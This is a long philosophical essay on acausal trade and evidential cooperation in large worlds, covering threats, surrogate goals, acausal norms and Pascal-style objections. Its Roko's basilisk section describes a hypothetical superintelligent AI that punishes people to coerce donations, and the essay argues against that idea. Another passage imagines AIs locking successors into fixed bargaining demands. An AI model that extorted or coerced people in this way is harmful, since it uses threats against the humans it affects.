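Yudkowsky thinks commitment races only occur between agents who will behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. In an example that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, two players have to divide $10. One demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 is fair, would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more, however early he committed. If he sincerely believes $6 is fair, they lose the money about one time in six instead of every time.

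Ada could treat Ben's threat similarly and yield with a probability just below one third. He would then gain nothing on average by threatening her. If he threatened her anyway, she would expect almost 6, compared with 5 if she always refused. But if carrying out the threat lowers Ben's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, he gains on average by threatening her whenever *y* is above one fifth, so her policy gives him a reason to make the threat it was meant to prevent. She would need to know his payoffs quite accurately, and she has no obvious way to learn them.

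Another approach is to make failed bargaining less destructive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and a 2017 blog post in which Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals". Ada might start to care about preventing something that doesn't otherwise matter to her, such as a certain pattern of pebbles, and become exactly as willing to yield to threats to make it as to threats against what she really values. Ben could then threaten to make the pattern. If she refused and he carried out his threat, he would lose 1 as before, but by her original values she would still have 10 instead of 5.

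Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that benefit all parties whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, values them because they don't shift bargaining power or require agreement about what is fair. But he warns that agents might not adopt them, and might make commitments that rule them out. He also describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other did. Isolated agents have a further problem, because Ada's surrogate goal protects her only if Ben knows about it.

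Agents who can observe one another could agree on a waiting period, in which each announces a commitment and decides whether to make it binding after seeing the others' announcements, but Ada and Ben have no way to make announcements. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating. A reciprocator could not easily follow this advice, because she has to model her partner before she can decide whether to help.

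### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat comes from a July 2010 LessWrong post by a user called Roko. He suggested that a benevolent superintelligent AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this would give more, making a good outcome more likely. The AI would particularly target those who had thought about the argument, because they could better predict what it would do. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasoned in this way.

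The argument alarmed some readers because it implied that merely hearing it put them in danger, which is why people call it a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, had terrible nightmares about such punishment. Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. Many outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument, although most commenters had rejected it. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading the idea.

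What people do helps determine whether the AI in the story ever exists, so it is not isolated from them as Ben is from Ada. But its threat resembles Ben's, because punishing people later can't change what they did earlier. The obvious objection is that the punishment would waste the AI's resources. A defender of acausal trade can't rely on this alone, because it is also the causalist's reason for not compromising with Ben. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2014.

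His other objection is that the AI would prefer to cheat, by having people believe the threat and then not carrying it out. It has a reason to carry it out only if people can tell beforehand whether it will, and they can't. Someone who pictures a vengeful machine will picture the same thing whether or not the real machine is vengeful. So the AI gains nothing by punishing anyone, just as the student in the earlier story gained nothing by leaving an apple that nobody would check. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

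A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, objected that an AI might think punishing people worth the resources if it made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. But punishment doesn't have this effect if people's expectations don't depend on what the AI will really do. One can still ask how much weight to give a tiny chance that they do, which is a question about Pascal's wager.

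*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* rejects what it describes as a consensus on LessWrong that acausal extortion does not work on people. It argues that by the time someone learns about the policy of refusing extortion, it may be too late to be sure that adopting it will help, and that rival AIs with conflicting demands might coordinate instead of cancelling one another out. Its main evidence that an AI would punish people is that many people remain deeply disturbed by the idea. This reasoning is backwards, because if people will be afraid whatever the AI does, their fear gives it no reason to punish them.

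Raemon reports that LessWrong's moderators hear from a worried newcomer about once a month. He says further explanation rarely helps, because the newcomer looks for an exception it didn't cover. He recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist. He also points out that vaguely imagining a future AI is nothing like simulating it in enough detail to make a deal with it.

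In a comment on Raemon's post, Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but he worries about what happens after people build advanced AI, when this reassurance no longer applies. The worry is reasonable because the best argument against the basilisk relies on human ignorance, which also prevents people from trading by reciprocity. An agent that could predict distant minds well enough to trade with them might also recognise their threats.

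### Acausal normalcy

Critch thinks people have become anxious about acausal trade mainly because they picture one partner at a time and ask what the worst one could do. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that this is a poor way to find good trades. A civilisation should ask what a wide range of others would value or accept, since a single act could then earn the goodwill of many. It would also have some influence over which norms prevail, partly by refusing certain kinds of trade. He believes moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

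Critch's leading candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before acting across it. Extortion seems to go against the spirit of this norm, because it is used to control what someone does on her own side. But it isn't obvious that the norm forbids Ben's threat, which he would carry out entirely within his own region.

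His follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), explains how isolated civilisations might arrive at the same norms. Two people who have to meet in Paris without having agreed on a place will probably both choose the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, Critch asks how a great variety of civilisations would answer a question such as "is lying bad?" if each was trying to give the most common answer. He argues that the most common answer becomes easier to guess as more participants join. Ada can reason about this without fearing or worshipping any particular being, or feeling confident that any particular civilisation exists, so she doesn't need to dwell on what one threatener might do.

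A commenter on the follow-up objected that the answer depends on how one asks the question. Civilisations might agree more readily that stealing from one's own group is bad but stealing from outsiders is good than that stealing in general is bad. Presumably they could make the same distinction about extortion.

A later review of *Acausal normalcy* accepts that it is useful to think about the whole network of traders instead of separate pairs, but doubts that its norms would be much like human morality. Most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to us, which would create a norm we couldn't have guessed. The reviewer adds that the usual reason people are given for being nice, that others will be nice to them, is weaker for an agent with little to fear. Other civilisations might think humans too primitive to count, or regard our treatment of animals as proof that we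 are defectors.

Another commenter asked why civilisations would settle on norms rather than combine their values into a single function and maximise it. Critch replied that they would need rules for combining their values, partly because an agent could exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get a larger share.

Critch doesn't claim that everyone would obey these norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and follow them. A norm against extortion between isolated agents also seems hard to enforce, because nobody can reach Ben or find out what he has done. The norm can deter him only if he expects his targets to refuse, or if agents he wants to trade with can predict that he is an extortionist and avoid him. Still, a widely shared norm would make refusal more effective. Even a threatener who couldn't tell agents apart would have no reason to threaten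 them if fewer than a third yielded.

### Whether correlation is safer

Trade by correlation seems less exposed to extortion than reciprocity does. If Ada relies on correlation, she doesn't consider how Ben in particular would respond to a refusal, so he gains nothing by committing to a threat. She also has less reason to join a commitment race, in which each bargainer tries to commit before learning what the other has done, because she is counting on her partners reasoning in the same way she does.

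Correlation might also discourage her from making threats, since her threatening others is evidence that similar agents will threaten her. Suppose she and Ben are perfectly correlated and each threatens the other. If both yield, she gains 2 and loses 2. If both refuse and carry out their threats, she loses 6.

This second protection is weaker when there are many agents. In the earlier example, there are a thousand value-sharers besides Ada and a thousand others. Suppose that each threatener picks a target from the opposite group and that every target yields. If Ada's correlation is 0.1 with each value-sharer and 0.01 with each of the others, deciding to threaten someone gains her an expected 202 through her own threat and those of her value-sharers, and loses her only 20 through the others' threats. So if DiGiovanni is right that agents are correlated mainly with those who share their values,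 correlation gives them little reason not to threaten everyone else. The others would be safe only because targets who rely purely on correlation have no reason to yield.

Threats can still matter if agents use a bargain to decide how much weight each set of values gets. Suppose Ada and Ben can divide the 28 they produce by cooperating however they like. With a fallback point of 10 each, the Nash solution gives them 14 each. If Ben's commitment to spoil his region lowers the fallback point to 5 for her and 9 for him, the solution gives her 12 and him 16. Ada can avoid this by insisting on a fallback point at which nobody tries to harm anyone. But she then has to decide what counts as trying to harm someone, and Ben may disagree. He could also try to get more weight for his values by creating many agents who share them. Correlation protects Ada from threats aimed at her in particular, but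 she can still lose if others manipulate the terms of the bargain.

### Invented partners

People can also use the idea of acausal trade to manipulate one another. A speaker might describe a distant agent that will reward a listener for doing what the speaker wants or punish her for refusing. The listener can't check the story, and if she already believes she should cooperate with agents she will never meet, she may feel she has no grounds to dismiss it.

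There is little evidence that people act on such stories. One commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that nobody changes what they invest in creating beneficial AI because of the basilisk. However, he had met two people, independently of each other, who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. Neither got the idea from the basilisk, and the commenter doesn't suggest that anyone had tricked them. Their hopes show that an imagined partner can appeal to people who have never heard of acausal trade.

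Suppose a speaker tells a woman that a distant civilisation will make a thousand people happy if she gives him $50. He could tell the same story whether or not the civilisation existed, so hearing it is no evidence that it does. He could just as easily have described a civilisation that would make them happy only if she kept the money. Unless she has an independent reason to think one is more likely than the other, she should consider them equally likely, and she gains nothing by paying him. Accepting evidential decision theory doesn't commit her to believing whatever she is told about distant agents.

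Oesterheld's method of guessing what distant agents want is harder to abuse in this way, because it starts from general facts about evolution and human psychology that a speaker can't make up. But people can still invent convenient partners, as he and Gloor warned in writing about superrationalizing.

Refusing threats also works better against the speaker than against Ben, because the speaker is nearby, can see who pays, and can learn that inventing partners is unprofitable. If the listener pays, the speaker has a reason to come back with another story and a larger demand.

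## The objection that it is Pascal's wager again

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think it unlikely that he exists, because the possible reward is so great. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008), one paragraph of his *Pensées* seems to contain at least three such arguments, and "Pascal's wager" usually refers to the last. That argument is that if heaven is infinitely good, any chance of it has infinite expected value, which no finite sacrifice can outweigh.

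Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gives a version of the wager without infinities. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 days and hands over the wallet. Nearly everyone thinks he should have kept it, but it is hard to say where he went wrong. Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, in which the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people (EA Forum, *Pascal's mugging*).

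Critics say that acausal trade asks Ada to make the same mistake, by giving up something definite for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. This isn't true of her original trade with Ben, in which she gives up 2 for a possible 6 and needs a correlation above one third. The objection applies when a huge number of agents makes up for a small probability, which can happen in two ways. Ada may be nearly certain that CDT is right, but act on EDT because so much more would be at stake if EDT were true. Or she may accept EDT but think that her choice is only slightly correlated with any particular distant agent's.

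### The evidentialist's wager

In *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right should still usually do what EDT recommends. Their first premise is that nobody should be certain of CDT, because well-informed people disagree about it. The second is that more is at stake if EDT is right, because each choice is then evidence about what many similar agents do, while those agents make no difference to the stakes under CDT. The third is that someone unsure between the theories should hedge by giving extra weight to the one under which more is at stake.

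In their example, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected the player to take only B, and none if it expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B. Under EDT, taking only B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives.

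Suppose the player is 99% sure of CDT. If she weights each difference by her confidence in the theory, she gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of taking both boxes and 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of taking only B. Suppose also that other people face the same choice, and that her taking only B makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. Each of them adds 0.088 lives to the difference under EDT. With 1,025 of them, that difference is 99 lives, and 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, so the two options are equally good. With any more, she should take only B.

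Ada's doubt about EDT works like her earlier doubt about whether partners exist. If a thousand agents share her values and a thousand others don't, and each has a 1% correlation with her, she should compromise if she gives EDT a probability above 5%. With a million agents in each group, the threshold falls to 0.005%.

As the number of agents grows, the comparison with Pascal becomes fair. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If all of those people faced the choice between the boxes, and their choices had a 1% correlation with the player's, she should take only B even if she gave EDT a probability of about one in 880 trillion. That is about the probability that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gives to the mugger having magic powers.

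Defenders of ECL agree that someone who reasons this way is the victim of a Pascal's mugging, but they deny that anyone should be so sure of CDT, and they seem to be right. Many philosophers favour one-boxing, and no argument justifies odds of trillions to one against them. Acting on a 10% probability that EDT is correct is more like buying insurance.

The wager also supports trade only indirectly, by supporting EDT. If DiGiovanni is right about value-sharers, EDT recommends selfishness too, so Ada has nothing to hedge.

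### Whether to hedge

MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with simple cases. Suppose the player knows that box A is empty, while box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that she would take only B. Under CDT, also taking box A makes no difference, but under EDT it lowers her expected winnings by $980,000. Even if she is 90% sure of CDT, she has nothing to lose by leaving the empty box. They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that would convince any reader which decision theory is correct. With lives at stake, a player who was unsure would be reckless not to pay $5 for it. But if she ought simply to do whatever the correct theory recommends, buying the book is a waste of $5.

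These cases make hedging attractive, but a hedger needs a rule for weighing the theories, and she can be unsure about that rule too. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest. If she gives that rule some weight, she has to hedge between hedging and not hedging, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and don't claim to have solved it. They therefore argue only that people who ought to hedge should generally follow EDT.

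Hedging also requires a common scale for what is at stake under each theory. Such a scale is notoriously hard to find in ethics, where someone torn between maximising welfare and respecting rights has no obvious way to decide how many lives a violated right is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier here because CDT and EDT assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use.

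A critic may object that this scale favours EDT from the start, because adding more agents raises the stakes under EDT and never under CDT. The reply is an example in which the stakes are higher under CDT. A player can take only box B, which may hold $20,000 for a good charity, or also take box A, which certainly holds $10,000 for it. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. The player has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, plays for half as much money, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT. Under EDT they would be $9,600 without the twin, but he cancels half of that, leaving $4,800.

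The example shows that the scale doesn't favour EDT by definition. EDT still dominates on that scale whenever there are enough similar agents whose choices don't cancel out, and MacAskill and colleagues believe that there are. A causalist could object that the lives those agents save aren't at stake in her decision. But that is true only if CDT is right, and the wager is meant for people who aren't certain that it is.

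### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what Ada does. If they were as numerous as those who tend to do the same, her compromise would be no evidence that more agents compromise overall. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. They add that if agents who tend to do the opposite were more common, EDT would recommend the other option, and the stakes would still be high.

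One critic thinks this reply confuses what is true with what the agent knows. One kind may well outnumber the other, but if Ada has no idea which, her choice gives her no evidence either way. The same was true of the barren planet, where the favour was worthless on average even though one group was certainly larger. The critic is right that the wager needs a positive reason to expect agreement.

Oesterheld gives two reasons to think that agents' decisions tend to agree. First, if we learnt that a randomly chosen agent had decided to cooperate, most of us would slightly raise our estimate of how many others do, which is the right response if decisions tend to agree. Second, evolution would be unlikely to produce an agent that reverses the result of its own reasoning.

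His other reason is mathematical. Each agent scores 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of two agents' scores is positive if they tend to choose alike and negative if they tend to differ, and it always lies between −¼ and ¼. Large numbers of agents can't all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. The variance of the total score can't be negative, so an average agent's covariances with all the others add up to at least −¼, however many others there are. If everyone acts alike, they can add up to a quarter of the number of others. In a group of a million, the sum can therefore range from −0.25 to nearly 250,000.

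This limits how much harm opposites could do, unless Ada has some reason to think she is unusual. It doesn't prove that her correlations are positive, and she could be unlike the average agent.

Evil twins, who choose as Ada does but have opposite values, are less of a problem for trade than for the player with the boxes. When Ada compromises, she and her twin both give weight to other agents' values, so he does less harm by her standards than he otherwise would.

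### Many small influences

Someone who accepts EDT can still find it suspicious that Ada's reason to compromise consists of many tiny probabilities. Oesterheld answers with the example of a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Nobody can say whether a particular ball is blue, but the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls. The chance that it contains fewer than 900 is below one in a thousand.

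Now suppose instead that all the balls were painted together, with a one in a thousand chance that every ball is blue and a 999 in 1,000 chance that none is. The expected number of blue balls is still a thousand, but the standard deviation is about 31,600. Someone who gave up a lot for the blue balls in this box would be gambling as Pascal did.

If a blue ball stands for an agent whose decision is linked to Ada's, the question is which box she has. Suppose there are a million agents like Ben and each has a 1% chance of being linked to her. If those chances are independent, she can be nearly certain that between 9,500 and 10,500 of them are. If they all depend on a single fact, there is a 99% chance that she is linked to nobody. (If a 1% correlation instead means a small but definite influence on each agent, she isn't gambling on whether links exist, and the expected effects simply add up.)

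She probably faces a mixture of two kinds of uncertainty. Some comes from differences in temperament and circumstances, which vary from one agent to the next, so their effects average out over a large population. But other doubts apply to every agent at once, so they don't average out however many agents there are. For example, EDT may be wrong, the universe may be small, or reasoning like ours may never carry over to minds that want different things.

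Suppose Ada thinks there is a 50% chance that links to agents like Ben are possible, and that if they are, each agent has a 2% chance of being linked to her. The average is again 1%, but now there is a 50% chance of about 20,000 links and a 50% chance of none. This bet is risky but not Pascalian. It would be Pascalian, whatever the size of the population, if the chance that any links were possible was one in a billion.

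Defenders of ECL say that only someone very confident of CDT should think that either all of her influences exist or none do, with a tiny chance that they exist. But a person could also think this because she doubts the argument's other premises. If Ada gives each of the six premises a 50% chance of being true, given those before it, the chance that all six are true is about 1.6%. If she gives each a 10% chance, it is one in a million. So the example of the balls answers the objection that her influence on each agent is small, but not the more general suspicion that the argument has too many doubtful steps.

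A small probability alone doesn't make an act Pascalian. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but people don't usually regard voting as giving in to a mugger. The EA Forum gives this example and defends work on unlikely but very large risks to humanity in the same way. The problem also arises outside acausal reasoning. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* imagines a stranger in a pub who asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday acts might affect it, rather than on magic. Anyone who maximises expected value needs an answer to it.

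Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that correlation can even make long shots safe. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a one in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people on average, but a cautious rescuer would refuse it. Suppose also that a million similar rescuers elsewhere face the same choice and will choose as she does. If they all gamble, and their attempts succeed or fail independently, they can expect to save about 27,000 more people than if they each save one for certain. The standard deviation is about 6,200, so the chance that they save fewer is below one in 100,000. Even a cautious person should then prefer the gamble. Wilkinson concludes that EDT in practice commits altruists to ignoring risk, and he allows that someone who finds this implausible could take it as an argument against EDT.

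The calculation depends on each rescuer's chance of success being independent of the others'. It doesn't support the argument of Bostrom's mugger, because if there is no magic in his case, there is presumably none in any other.

### Rival gods and prayer

The best-known reply to Pascal is that he considered only one god. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* lists this "many-gods objection" among the classic challenges. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, says most people probably regard it as decisive, though he disputes its more ambitious form. One defence of Pascal is that even with rival gods, people still have a reason to worship one of them and hope for the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* gives two answers to this defence. Infinite rewards might come from something other than a god, such as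 a machine that delivers supreme pleasure whatever people believe. Or there might be what Martin (1983) called a "perverse master", who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't.

Ada's possible partners may want conflicting things from her, like the rival gods in Pascal's wager. As discussed earlier, these wants can cancel out, and this problem is serious whenever someone presents her with a single partner and a single demand.

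But infinite rewards make the problem much worse for Pascal. If one god is a thousand times more likely to exist than another and both offer infinite bliss, the expected reward is infinite either way, so evidence about which god exists doesn't change the calculation. Ada's rewards are finite, so if she learns that one kind of partner is more common, its wishes count for more, and a small difference may be enough to decide what she should do.

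Ada also has reasons to think that perverse partners are rare. An agent that rewards cooperation can benefit from getting cooperation in return, while one that punishes its helpers gains nothing, so evolution should produce more of the first kind. And if Ada relies on correlation, she doesn't have to bet on a particular partner, because she gives weight to many sets of values at once. The objection is a greater problem for someone who relies on reciprocity, because they depend on particular partners.

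People who compare acausal trade with prayer usually mean to ridicule it. One defender accepts the comparison and replies that prayer is a good bet if the chance of an answer justifies the effort. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain how to work out the chance. The bet depends on how much more likely the good outcome is if one prays than if one doesn't, which corresponds to *p* − *q* in Ada's case. If a believer counts the effort of praying as a loss of 1 and the outcome as a gain of 1,000, the difference must be more than one in a thousand for prayer to be worthwhile. If she believes in a god who would help her anyway, the difference is zero and she has no reason to pray.

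The comparison with religious belief is unfair to Ada because her reasons for expecting partners come from cosmology and evolution, and she can revise them as evidence comes in, whereas believers often rely on testimony or tradition. It is also generous to her, because she has to defend a kind of dependence that prayer doesn't require. People who pray usually think that someone hears them, but Ada knows that Ben will never hear from her.

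### Cluelessness about distant effects

Philosophers call an agent clueless if she has no idea whether the unforeseen effects of her acts will be good or bad overall. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver, change whom he meets, and so change who is born centuries later. If Ada's choices are also evidence about countless distant agents, some of whom she would find incomprehensible, she has far more to be clueless about. For all she knows, her compromise is evidence of something terrible in another galaxy.

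Defenders of ECL reply that she can't escape this by refusing to trade. If her choices are evidence about strange minds, that includes a choice to be selfish or to spend her time improving the lives of farm animals. The unknown connections exist whether she thinks about them or not. This is a good answer to anyone who treats selfishness as the safe option.

A critic might instead propose that she act as though there were no such connections, because only then can she tell what is best. But she would still be making a wager, betting on one picture of the world because it makes her decisions easier, however improbable that picture is. Someone who followed this policy everywhere would have to ignore most of what makes large decisions difficult.

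Even if acausal influence is improbable, uncertainty about its effects can dominate a decision. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that her choices carry no evidence about distant agents, in which case some act is worth 10. If they do carry such evidence, she can say only that the act is worth between −5,000 and 10,000. Its expected value is then between −491 and 1,009, so she still can't tell whether to do it. As in the evidentialist's wager, the stakes are so large under evidential decision theory (EDT) that a small probability of EDT can dominate her decision, and for the same reason, so can her ignorance about which act is best according to EDT.

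Cluelessness counts against all reasoning about remote consequences, but it is particularly awkward for someone persuaded to trade by the size of the stakes. She can't appeal to the vast number of agents to show that trade matters and then ignore that number when asked how she knows the effect is good. She needs independent evidence about whether the effect is good or bad, which Oesterheld looks for in the evolution of values.

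### Infinite universes

If the universe is infinite, it may be impossible to add up the results of Ada's choice. Suppose infinitely many agents get 14 each if she compromises and 10 each if she doesn't. Ordinary arithmetic for infinite quantities gives the same infinite total in both cases, so she would have no reason to prefer either.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a way round this that Frank Arntzenius developed from a proposal by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. On this approach, as a region around Ada grows without limit, one act is better than another if its expected value is higher at every size beyond a certain point. If a region contains *N* value-sharers and *N* others, all with a 1% correlation with her, compromise gains her 0.06*N* and loses her 2 + 0.02*N*, a net gain of 0.04*N* − 2. This is positive in every region with more than 50 of each, so she should compromise.

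The rule saves the calculation but brings back Pascal's wager in its original form. As the region expands, the stakes under EDT grow without limit, while those under CDT stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues point out that any probability above zero that EDT is correct is therefore enough to justify following it. They present this as support for their argument, but a critic could reasonably take it as a sign of a mistake, since anyone with the slightest doubt about CDT would have to act as though it were false.

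Whether compromise wins under the rule can also depend on where people are. Everyone whom agents like Ada help could be moved further away from her, and everyone whom opposite agents help moved nearer, so that the second group is always ahead in any finite region. The rule would then give the opposite verdict, even though the same people exist and are exactly as well off as before. This violates the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that anyone who accepts this principle and some other plausible assumptions must conclude that many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that someone who wants to avoid such widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports their wager.

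Defenders of ECL say that infinity is a problem for everyone. That is partly true, because a donation to charity doesn't change the total value of an infinite universe either. But a causalist who helps ten people can compare two worlds that differ only in what happens to those ten. If her act has finitely many effects, she can add them up in any order and get the same answer. An evidentialist has to compare worlds that differ in infinitely many places, where the order of adding can change the answer. Infinity is therefore a greater difficulty for acausal trade than for ordinary attempts to do good, unless the ordinary act also has effects that go on forever.

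## The objection that it should not change what anyone does

A person can accept that agents like Ada have reason to trade with agents like Ben and still see no reason to live differently herself. She may think she knows too little about distant agents for them to affect which career she chooses or how she gives away money. Buhler took this position on ECL in his 2023 essay.

### Buhler's default

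Buhler argues that people should assume ECL changes nothing unless they find solid evidence that it does, a starting point he calls the "no-big-deal prior". He thinks ECL should change a person's priorities only if she meets three conditions. She needs linked partners whose values differ from hers. She must be able to find out what those values are and how common each one is, at least well enough to derive some useful rules. And she must know of something she can do that serves the resulting compromise better than pursuing her own aims would. Buhler focuses on the second condition and says he hasn't thought carefully about the other two.

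Oesterheld's evidence about evolved creatures would help her if her linked partners were typical of everyone willing to cooperate acausally. Buhler thinks they are not, because linked agents usually share an origin and therefore values. A defender could instead claim that the partners with different values are typical. But those partners must have become linked to her in some unusual way, and it would be surprising if every kind of cooperator were equally likely to do so. The defender could also try to work out each way a link might form and predict the values of the resulting partners. Buhler thinks a change of mood can break a link, so this would require extraordinarily accurate simulations, which might use more resources than trade could bring in. He concludes that someone who tries to help her partners is much more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain.

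That comparison of probabilities doesn't settle whether a favour is worth doing, because the sizes of the gain and the loss matter too. Suppose a favour lowers Ada's payoff by 2 and has a 10% chance of bringing her 30 in return. She will lose nine times out of ten, but on average she comes out ahead by 1. Buhler's better point is that nobody can say whether the chance is 10% or 1%, or whether a misjudged favour does harm. This uncertainty is a good reason not to change careers because of ECL, but a weaker reason to refuse favours that require almost nothing of the giver.

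### Carlsmith's doubt

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects CDT, has a different worry. In a 2021 passage that Buhler quotes, he suspects that efforts to influence agents across the multiverse with our current understanding "will end up looking very misguided in hindsight", even if the decision theory behind them is right. He thinks we are on an early rung of what Bostrom calls the "ladder of deliberation", on which a plan seems good, then bad, then good again as someone thinks about it longer, with no end in sight.

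The debate about value-sharers has already had such reversals. Compromise first seemed a gain, then a loss, and then perhaps a gain again for favours that require little sacrifice. Better evidence about partners' values would answer Buhler, but Carlsmith could still expect another reversal that nobody has thought of. But his doubt doesn't show in which direction present efforts are mistaken. It counts most against large sacrifices and irreversible steps, and hardly at all against further research.

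### Three guesses about how much it matters

Some people who have worked on ECL have guessed at its practical importance. None of their guesses is near zero, though they measure different things.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden considers efforts to make misaligned AI treat distant civilisations better. (A misaligned AI is one whose values are very different from those its makers intended.) He guesses that ECL makes these efforts 1.5 to 10 times as important as they would otherwise be. He doesn't estimate how important they are without ECL, so they could still matter little with it.

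His model compares benefiting one's own values with benefiting those of a randomly chosen civilisation. Let *f* be the average overlap between Ada's values and other civilisations' values. Before she considers ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth *f* times as much to her as an equal benefit to her own values. Let *k* be her average correlation with civilisations that don't share her values, divided by her average correlation with those that do. If she helps others, that is evidence that correlated civilisations also help others, and ECL multiplies the importance of helping them by

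1 + *k*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

Finnveden puts *f* at about 18% and *k* at one third, which gives about 2.5. Other inputs give very different results:

| Overlap *f* | Correlation ratio *k* | Multiplier | Resulting weight on a random civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1/100 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 18% | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 18% | 1 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 1% | 1/3 | 34 | 0.34 |

The last row has by far the largest multiplier, but only because Ada cared so little about other civilisations at first. She still ends up giving them less weight than in the second row. In the first row, which is roughly what someone who agrees with DiGiovanni about value-sharers might expect, ECL makes almost no difference.

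So the result depends on *k*, about which Finnveden says he feels "pretty clueless". He refers readers to two discussions of it, including a blog post by Treutlein that argues for acting as if one's choices were correlated with agents who aren't exact copies. A commenter pointed out that such agents might still share one's values, in which case the argument doesn't support a high *k*. One third is also the ratio at which Ada's original bargain breaks even in a large population with equal numbers on each side. If Finnveden's guess is right, she gains only from favours that require less sacrifice than the one in the payoff table.

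*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* reports the other two guesses. Oesterheld guessed in conversation that he would be indifferent between a universe in which everyone in a similar decision situation acts on ECL and one in which nobody does, but those who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times their original resources. For comparison, Ada's payoff rises from 10 to 14 when she and Ben both compromise, which is like multiplying her resources by 1.4 if her payoff is proportional to them. Oesterheld's range measures the gain when a whole class of agents cooperates, not the effect of one person's good deeds on Earth.

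In emails, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared ECL with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He guessed that if an angel told us what ECL recommends, how seriously to take it and whether anyone could put it into effect, this would be worth 5% to 10% as much as if the angel answered every question about alignment. He had guessed that building an AI that follows ECL's recommendations might be 20% as good as building an aligned one, and 20% as tractable. Multiplying these gives 4%, and he thought ECL could add value in other ways too. He later remarked that both 20% figures seemed too low, which suggests his total was also too low, but he didn't replace any of the numbers.

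These are personal judgments by people who found the idea interesting enough to work on. They can't confirm one another because they are estimates of different quantities: a multiplier on one kind of project, an equivalent amount of resources, and a share of the value of alignment. They do show that informed people disagree with Buhler, though none of those people has the evidence he asks for.

### What would change now

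Finnveden proposes more modest practical changes than these numbers might suggest. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden) considers people who want to improve the far future, some mainly by creating good lives and others mainly by preventing suffering. He thinks each person's decisions give at least 10% as much evidence about what people with the other priority will decide as about people who share her own. If so, she should give the others' values at least 10% of the weight she gives hers. For example, she should give up 1 unit of what she values if that gives the others more than 10 units of what they value.

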